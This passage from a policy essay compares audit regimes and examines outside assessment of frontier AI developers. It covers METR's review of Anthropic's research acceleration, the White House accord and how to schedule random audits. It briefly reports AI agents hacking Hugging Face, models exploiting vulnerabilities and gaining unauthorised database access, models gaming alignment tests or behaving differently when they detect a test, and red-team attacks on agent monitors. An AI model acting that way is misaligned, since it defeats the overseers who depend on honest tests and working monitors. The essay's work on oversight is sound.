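| Limits on the auditor | No job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | Ten years at most, no related side business, no fee tied to the result |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under this law | Recommendations, a public reply and a possible investigation |

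Predictability probably does less harm here than it did in Chile's fish markets. A New York auditor normally works from data on past applicants, and Google's 2025 report covers June 2024 to May 2025. An auditee cannot change its past conduct just before an audit, but it may be able to influence which data the auditor sees. New York's rules, for example, do not fix the period that the data must cover, although the summary should explain any limits.

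A legal duty to be audited is supposed to set p, the audit probability in the deterrence condition, to 1. In New York, it did so only for employers that accepted that the law covered them. If an employer posted a flawed audit, city staff were likely to check its website, but they missed most of what the state auditors found. An employer that posted nothing could expect no review unless someone complained. Suppose one in 100 employers that broke the law this way drew a telephone complaint, and a quarter of the calls got through, as in the Comptroller's test. The department would hear about one such employer in 400. Posting nothing was therefore safer than publishing an audit, which could also give evidence to someone with a discrimination claim.

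An EU platform cannot avoid an audit this way, because the Commission designates platforms by their number of users and outsiders notice if a report is missing. Audits are clearly more likely under the EU's scheme than under New York's.

The EU regime's weaker terms are d, the chance that the audit finds a violation, and s, the chance that a sanction follows. Nobody has published a systematic recheck of the platforms' audits like the Comptroller's in New York, so the detection rate is unknown. The many negative opinions show that auditors find some failures, but not what share. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than New York's $1,500 a day, but an auditor's negative opinion does not trigger one. The Commission has to build its own case first, and it can choose not to penalize a platform even after a very critical audit.

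## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

New York employers and the largest EU platforms must by law arrange yearly audits, whereas frontier developers mostly give outside assessors access by agreement. The company chooses the assessors, agrees with them on what they may see, and can usually keep confidential details out of the public report.

An audit compares its subject with established criteria, and few exist for the most serious risks from AI, so it may be too early to call this work auditing. Cotra (2026) raises this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. Cotra works at METR (Model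 Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that carries out many of these assessments.

### Who assesses, who pays and who publishes

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its list of publications, METR's *Updates*, includes several kinds of work from 2026:

- It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.
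- It published four reviews of reports that Anthropic had written about the risks of its own models.
- One employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

METR also briefly investigated how AI agents behaved when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

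Other assessors are more specialized or have government backing. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers and users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with Anthropic and other developers on the safety and security of their models. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

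AI developers do not always pay their outside assessors. METR took no money from Anthropic for its largest project with the company, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said that it offers to pay assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on what they find.

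METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time over those two months. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had withheld anything important to those conclusions.

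Finding a flaw does not guarantee that the developer will fix it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the monitoring flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Assessors with confidential access can also become targets. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

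### Anthropic's August risk report

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is the most detailed example of these arrangements. Part of that work was to check the company's statements about AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains it, the company meets the threshold under two conditions:

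1. It observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote the threshold and also judges whether the company has met it. An outside reviewer can test that judgement but has no standard of its own.

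In the first such review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

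The next risk report came out in mid-August, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. METR reviewed two of the report's four risk areas, automated research and misalignment.

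METR received a private version of the report as well as the public one, and the two differed on how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares them:

| Version | Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

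Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic measured something uncertain and reported which side of a threshold its best estimate fell on. Its single figure just under the threshold is therefore very different from the many false readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat. But Anthropic's public wording left out the uncertainty, and readers could have learned this only from someone who had seen both versions.

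In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. The public had only Anthropic's version until the review appeared on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the report and sixteen weeks after the date the report covered.

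### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. METR staff had worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, for a total of roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes figures on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

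Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. From this evidence alone, a sceptic could reasonably argue that there had been little acceleration.

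METR's confidence came largely from evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of progress in algorithms
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Mowshowitz notes that METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can do little to check these two findings, which matter most for predicting what happens next.

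METR did have one protection, because its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much to discount the public evidence, whereas job applicants get no such information from a New York employer that posts nothing.

Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance, and redactions removed little of importance from the four-company pilot in early 2026. Those projects examined whether a model might sabotage its developer or escape its control, whereas the November assessment examined how fast Anthropic can improve its models, which is valuable information to competitors. If that explains the difference, the public will tend to see least where an assessment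 concerns a company's commercial advantage.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But without this kind of check, an outsider would find it very hard to verify a company's claims about the resources it devotes to safety.

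In the week METR published, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the change, but Anthropic had the same data and more, and the models were improving.

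The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade then tried to see the missing evidence, and wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to provide the full report or the omitted information, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

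Anthropic's refusal is understandable, since a leak could speed up the competition that the company says it wants to slow down. But EU regulators receive unredacted audits of the largest platforms. METR's assessment was voluntary, and Anthropic treated the committee's request as one it could decline. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

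### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement followed the hack of Hugging Face and calls from several AI executives to slow development of the most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

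Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies would adopt internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, give the responsible staff enough authority, have outsiders assess the controls, and have an independent board committee review progress. Anthropic describes the outside-assessment pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could therefore choose a research group like METR or a more conventional audit firm.

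The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the following, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for building technical safety controls |
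| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments specifies what the auditors may see or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

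The auditor also arrives a month before the minimum standards do, so at first there may be nothing to audit against. Each company writes its own internal standards, and a company that expects a strict auditor could be tempted to make them easy to meet. The first audits of EU platforms had a similar weakness.

The accord has no penalties. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it, and Trump described it as "morally binding". In the deterrence condition, the accord brings p close to 1 for the six signatories but does not raise s, the chance of a sanction. If the findings became public, bad publicity or lost customers could still hurt a company that failed an audit.

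### Evaluators who work inside the company

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how such assessments should work. The leaders of several frontier developers had just called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like that of senior staff. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the idea and sets five conditions for it. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some other signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work if companies agreed, though this does not make the conditions less sensible.

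METR's assessment of research at Anthropic met some of these conditions better than others. The right-hand column uses details from Bot Mutiny and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Condition in the letter | METR's assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, who disclose conflicts of interest | No payment except free tokens. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |
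| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | METR published its disagreement over the August risk report |
| Public findings and evidence, with redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | METR published its findings, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies |
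| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Extensive data and interviews, but no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |

As the fourth row shows, an auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the company it audits. METR needs access to do this kind of work, and only the developers can give it, so METR could lose its access much as an Indian audit firm that reported too much pollution could lose its fee. METR still disagreed openly with Anthropic, but a smaller organisation with fewer other projects might find this harder.

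Later assessments may come closer to the fifth condition. On 15 October, two weeks before the work at Anthropic ended, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic also says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It argues that deep access can replace some public disclosure, because evaluators can read sensitive material and share reasoned conclusions about the risks. The letter's signatories regard embedded evaluation as complementing public transparency and wider access for other researchers, not replacing either.

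The letter calls for standard, enforceable conditions and gives as an example AEF-1, the forum's own standard for the terms on which outsiders evaluate AI systems. Early adopters include SecureBio, the research nonprofit Transluce, and METR, which used it in the four-company pilot.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The word "audit" can otherwise describe both a week of testing through a public interface and a year of work inside the company. The levels range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The White House commitments don't specify a level, so a brief check by one firm and a long investigation by another could both count as compliance.

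### What the law requires

EU rules come closest to requiring outside assessment. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They may skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

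Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories choose their own evaluators, but the Act separately allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

US state laws have mostly relied on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers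 to publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not require them to hire an auditor. At the federal level, Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes legislation.

A disclosure law can still make an outside assessment more consequential. California's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An assessor who has read both a company's private risk report and its public one is well placed to notice such a statement. The wording in Anthropic's August report would make a poor test case, since 1.97 is less than 2 and METR agreed that the risk was low. But a developer whose public and private reports differed more seriously would have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to deny assessors access to the private version. California's act does not require developers to grant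 that access.

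## How often to audit AI developers, and what to leave to chance

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The White House commitments that Stan reported set a date for hiring an auditor but no interval between audits.

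A yearly audit is a reasonable minimum, but a lot can change at a frontier developer in a year. Less than three months after its August risk report, Anthropic changed its answer on whether it met its own threshold for automated research.

The field experiments support a high audit probability. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing expenditures on Indonesian road projects, and a fivefold rise in audit risk cut corrupt purchases in Brazil by nearly half. Neither experiment tested how often to audit the same organization again, so the argument for any particular interval depends on theory and on how fast AI companies change.

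### Too few developers for a lottery

Brazil used a lottery because its auditors could visit only a small share of its more than 5,500 municipalities each year. If each municipality had a 5% chance of being audited in a given year, about 275 would still be audited. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had the same 5% chance, there would be no audit in about three years out of four (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

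With only six companies to audit, it is feasible to audit all of them instead of choosing some at random. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. It dealt mainly with one question, and an audit of a whole company would take far more work. But even 20 times as much work at each of the six companies would occupy only about 60 people for a year, though finding that many qualified people might be harder than paying them.

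A lottery also leaves some auditees unchecked, including some that will misbehave. That is tolerable when the auditees are small municipalities, but a single unaudited frontier developer could do more harm than audits of the other five prevent. Each developer should therefore be audited every year. Random selection is more useful within each audit, for choosing the dates, the models, claims and logs to examine, and the staff to interview.

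### The theory of random audits and its limits

In 1989, the economists Mookherjee and Png studied how a tax authority should audit when it costs money to check a taxpayer's income. They found that, under very general conditions, the authority should audit some tax returns at random and reward the audited taxpayers it finds honest.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an audit always exposes cheating, and taxpayers care only about the average outcome. If cheating gains G and costs F when an audit exposes it, an audit probability of G ÷ F is enough to make honesty pay, and any audits beyond that are wasted. A reward R for honest taxpayers who get audited lowers the necessary probability to

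p = G ÷ (F + R)

because a cheat who gets audited pays the penalty and also misses the reward. With a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $4,000, the authority has to audit 25% of returns. A $1,000 reward reduces this to 20%. For an AI developer, a good public report could serve as the reward, as it did for honest mayors in Brazil.

The argument holds only if the penalty is large enough. Under the full deterrence condition, which allows for missed violations and unpunished findings, the audit probability needed to deter violations without a reward is G ÷ (d × s × F). If the result is above 1, even guaranteed audits do not deter violations.

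This can easily happen when the law caps the penalty. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois act caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a repeat violation and the state penalises half of those it learns about. Even if an audit is certain, the expected penalty is then at most $750,000, and a developer might gain far more than that by skipping a slow safety test before a release. Lost customers and lawsuits could cost the developer more than the fine, but an audit scheme should not depend on them. Even without a legal cap, a company cannot pay more than it owns.

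Penalties also come too late if one failure can be catastrophic. A tax authority that misses a cheat this year can collect the money later, so its audits only need to work on average. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, reports that AI models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. To prevent the worst of them, an auditor has to find the weakness before anyone exploits it.

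A penalty also can't deter a mistake that nobody knows about. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse. A heavier fine might have made staff check more carefully, but more frequent outside checks would have had a more direct chance of finding the gap.

Audits therefore have to produce information as well as deter, and the two purposes call for different timing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modelled a regulator that inspects a company whose profits depend on its reputation for quality. If the regulator mainly wants the company to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If it mainly wants to know the company's quality, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because a random visit may come too soon after the last one to reveal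 much. Restaurant hygiene inspections are timed randomly, while American aircraft checks happen at fixed intervals, some every 400 to 600 flight hours.

AI developers need both. They have commercial reasons to cut corners, and even an honest developer may not know what its models can do.

### Matching audits to the pace of change

Each simple way of timing an audit has a weakness. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a company free to choose when to commission a review can wait until its compliance looks good. Yearly reviews are standard in many industries but may be too slow for frontier AI. If only particular events trigger a review, problems can grow unnoticed when no such event happens for a long time.

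In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose combining scheduled audits, audits triggered by specific events, and constant monitoring, depending on how quickly each part of a company changes. The first three columns of the table summarise their scheme, and the last lists some places where random checks could fit.

| What auditors examine | How it changes | When to examine it | What to leave to chance |
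|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | Slowly | A deep review once or twice a year | Which staff to interview and which past decisions to reopen |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | In steps | A review whenever one occurs | Which supposedly minor changes to review as well |
| Model behaviour, settings, how people use the system | Constantly | Automatic monitoring that raises an alert | Which logs a human auditor reads |

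Brundage and colleagues would consider how much risk each part of the company carries and how much assurance the audit is meant to provide, as well as how quickly that part changes. A slow-changing practice that protects against model theft may need more frequent checks than a fast-changing feature that can do little harm.

They also want audit conclusions to expire. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Companies that hold information-security certificates already must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation firms must seek an amended approval when changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. But AI systems change more often, and there is no agreement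 yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

That makes the middle row of the table the easiest to evade. If the developer decides which changes are material, it has the same kind of discretion as a New York employer that decides whether the hiring law covers its software. To test those decisions, an auditor could draw some of the changes classed as minor from the developer's full list and review them as if they were major. The list should include models that only the company's own staff use, since there may never be a release to trigger a review of them.

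### Drawing records, models, claims and people

Random sampling lets an auditor test a huge body of records by checking a few. If a share r of safety records break the rules and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of records break the rules, checking 100 at random finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This chance is almost the same whether the company has 10,000 records or 10 million. The table shows how it changes with the share of bad records and the number of checks.

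| Share of records that break the rules | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Random sampling can expose recurring behavior but is poor at finding rare events. If a model helped with a weapon in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it. An auditor looking for that conversation needs automatic screening and informed suspicion about where to look.

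The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor misses half of them, the 87% falls to 63%. The draw also has to come from a complete list. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a company's use of computing power to reveal significant AI systems that it has not shown its auditors. They also suggest comparing public and private documents and protecting employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial audit standards already provide.

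Choosing models at random is useful because a developer may have many versions and would prefer to present the one that tests best. The auditor could examine the most capable model in every audit, along with a few others chosen at random from all those trained or used since the last audit.

Auditors can choose which claims to check in the same way. They could check every claim on which a risk report's overall conclusion depends, plus a random sample of the rest, drawn after the company has finished writing. The company would then have to make sure all its claims would survive a check.

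The auditor needs to interview the people who made the important decisions, and random selection won't reliably find them. But interviewing a few randomly chosen employees can reveal whether ordinary practice matches the official account. If 5% of relevant staff knew about a skipped test, 15 random interviews would reach at least one of them about 54% of the time, though that person would still have to be willing to talk.

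Random checks don't work if the company learns in advance which periods will be checked. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 periods, four of which an auditor checks. The company overstated the figure by five percentage points whenever it expected no check. When it knew which periods the auditor had drawn, it reported honestly in those four and was never caught. When the auditor kept the draw private, the company was caught in all 30 runs, whether it overstated the figure every time or tried to guess the schedule. To escape by guessing, it had to pick all four periods correctly, a one in 495 chance.

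More frequent checks did not help when the evidence was thin. The simulated auditor raised an alarm only if the gap between the reported and true shares was larger than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. For a share near 50%, this margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases but 9.8 points with 100. A company that based its report on only 100 cases could therefore overstate the figure by five points in every period and pass every audit. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the trick at the first audit, though the same rule would flag an honest company that had only a few cases to report.

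The simulated companies in Burnat and Davidson's study follow fixed scripts, so the simulation cannot show how often real companies would try such things. But it does show that an auditor who monitors a system continuously should also set the sample size.

### Unannounced visits

A fixed schedule tells the auditee when it is safe. On the first day of each month, an auditor could instead roll a die and visit a developer that month if it shows a six. The developer would get 12 × 1/6 = 2 visits a year on average, as many as under a half-yearly schedule. But there would be no safe period after a visit:

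| | Visit every six months | One-in-six chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of visits a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of another visit in the month after a visit | 0% | 17% |
| Chance of another visit within three months | 0% | 42% |
| Chance of a year without a visit | 0% | 11% |
| Average wait before a visit can reveal a new problem | About 3 months | About 6 months |

The last two rows show that a problem starting at an arbitrary moment goes about twice as long before the next visit when visits are random as when they follow a fixed schedule. This is because random visits sometimes cluster and sometimes leave long gaps. The longer delay may be worth accepting if the developer would hide the problem from a visitor it expected. If the developer does not know about the problem, surprise has no benefit and the fixed schedule is better.

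A limit on the gap between visits prevents the worst of these delays. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on automated scheduling, describes a method for scheduling inspections so that the chance of a visit hardly depends on past visits, but no gap exceeds a maximum. With a 12-month maximum, a developer that had gone 11 months without a visit would know that one was coming within a month, but it would never have been able to rule out a visit.

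Varas and colleagues reach a different compromise for a regulator that values both effort and information. After an inspection, the company gets a fixed break. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately, and the rest face the same chance of a visit at any time. In their model, the break need not ruin incentives, because quality changes slowly and neglect during the break can still show at the next inspection. A break would be riskier for conduct that a company can switch on and off.

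That distinction helps decide which checks should be unannounced. Training records and old decisions stay available, so an auditor can examine them on a known date, just as Brazil's auditors examined past spending. Surprise matters more for checking whether staff follow the rules for handling a model's files, or whether the monitoring of AI agents is running. Chile's fish vendors adapted quickly when visits followed a routine. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an earlier version of that study, found hiding about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule.

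A developer could have one deep review a year on a known date, further reviews for releases and incidents, and a few short, unannounced visits. No experiment has tested this combination on AI companies. Since the unannounced visits would be short, an auditor could start with two a year and adjust the number depending on whether they reveal problems that the scheduled reviews miss.

### Security and cost

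Developers can reasonably object that surprise access is dangerous. Their most valuable files are targets for thieves and foreign governments, and someone who arrives unannounced and demands to see them might not be an auditor. Assessors can be targets too, as the theft of METR's key showed.

Only the date and the subject of a check have to be a surprise. The company can approve the auditors, their equipment and the information-handling rules months ahead. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, and splitting the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Companies already use similar arrangements when they show confidential files to a possible buyer.

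Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator run tests in a protected computing environment, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They have tried it only on small systems that were not in production. Embedded evaluators may be more practical for now, because an evaluator who already works at the developer's offices can ask for a randomly chosen log without a special visit.

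Surprise is also harder to achieve with the models themselves, which sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

The cost objection is stronger for large checks than for small ones. An unannounced month-long review could waste the auditors' time and the company's, since the right people might be away. Pulling 100 records or holding three interviews without warning causes little disruption. Varas and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's conclusion that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. If an auditor can afford very few checks, announcing them at least gives the company a reason to comply in the areas that will be checked.

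### A lottery among companies that use AI

Employers, banks, hospitals and other deployers of AI tools are too numerous for a public agency to audit thoroughly every year, so the agency could still choose among them by lottery. Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors with limited capacity usually begin with complaints or signs of risk. In New York City, complaints have been a poor guide to problems with hiring software.

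The city could instead pick employers at random from all those above a certain size, whether or not they have published an audit. Suppose it picked 200 and required each to state whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, to prove that the exemption applies. If 30 were breaking the law, the city could estimate that about 15% of all such employers were, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 20%. Nobody now knows whether the figure is 2% or 50%. The results could also show which industries or products deserve targeted checks.

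Two hundred checks would be much less effective as a deterrent. Among 10,000 employers, each would face a 2% chance of a check each year, below even the ordinary risk in Brazil. One answer is to concentrate the checks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that it can be best for police to watch some people heavily for a while, at randomly chosen times. They found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding.

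The city might divide the 10,000 employers into ten industries of equal size, draw one at random each year, announce the result, and make all 200 checks there. Employers in that industry would face a 20% chance of being checked instead of 2%, which might be enough to make them comply when 2% was not. Those in the other nine could relax until the next draw, unless the checks also covered their use of AI tools in earlier years.

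## What to publish, and how outsiders can add to audits

Audits deter misconduct only if somebody acts on the findings, however the regulator chooses whom to audit. In Brazil, prosecutors and voters did. But voters don't elect the heads of AI companies, and prosecutors have few AI laws to enforce, so other people would have to impose consequences on companies when audits find problems.

### Who could act on an AI audit

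| Who | What they can do | What they need to learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Stop a release or replace executives | Everything, including disputes the auditor could not settle | Before the decision to release or expand use |
| Business customers | Demand a fix or change supplier | How the model performs in their kind of work, and how rivals compare | Before signing or renewing a contract |
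| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | How likely and how large the losses from a deployed system are | Before setting the price, and after major changes |
| Investors | Sell shares or vote against directors | Failures large enough to affect the company's value | Before buying, and soon after a serious finding |
| Regulators | Investigate, fine or restrict | The full evidence | As soon as the auditor confirms a serious problem |
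| Courts | Award damages or impose penalties | Who knew what, and when | During a case, which may come years later |

Boards can act fastest on an audit's findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that developers make one senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it accepts and report its progress. But a board may want to keep a bad finding quiet as much as the executives do, so it can't be the only audience.

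Customers have less influence over a developer that depends little on sales. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling its systems a priority. Governments could refuse to buy AI for health care or defence unless the developer has passed an audit of a stated depth.

Some insurers are starting to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage, while others sell special policies for it. Until it is clear who bears the losses, insurers and their clients have little reason to demand audits. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the use of AI systems than for the development of frontier models, where the risks are too uncertain to price.

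Investors can react strongly to bad news about safety. Raji and colleagues mention the drug company SuperGen, whose shares plunged after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated the safety and effectiveness of its cancer drug. But investors care mainly about losses to the company, and an AI developer may never have to pay for much of the harm its models cause to others.

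Giving courts access to audit evidence may lead developers to share less with evaluators, or to write less down. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a developer shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to force their disclosure. The developer and evaluator can agree in advance how to respond to a court's demand, but this can't remove the risk.

### When an audit named companies

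The most direct evidence on how AI companies respond to publicity comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers had sent the results to the companies about seven weeks before publicly naming them.

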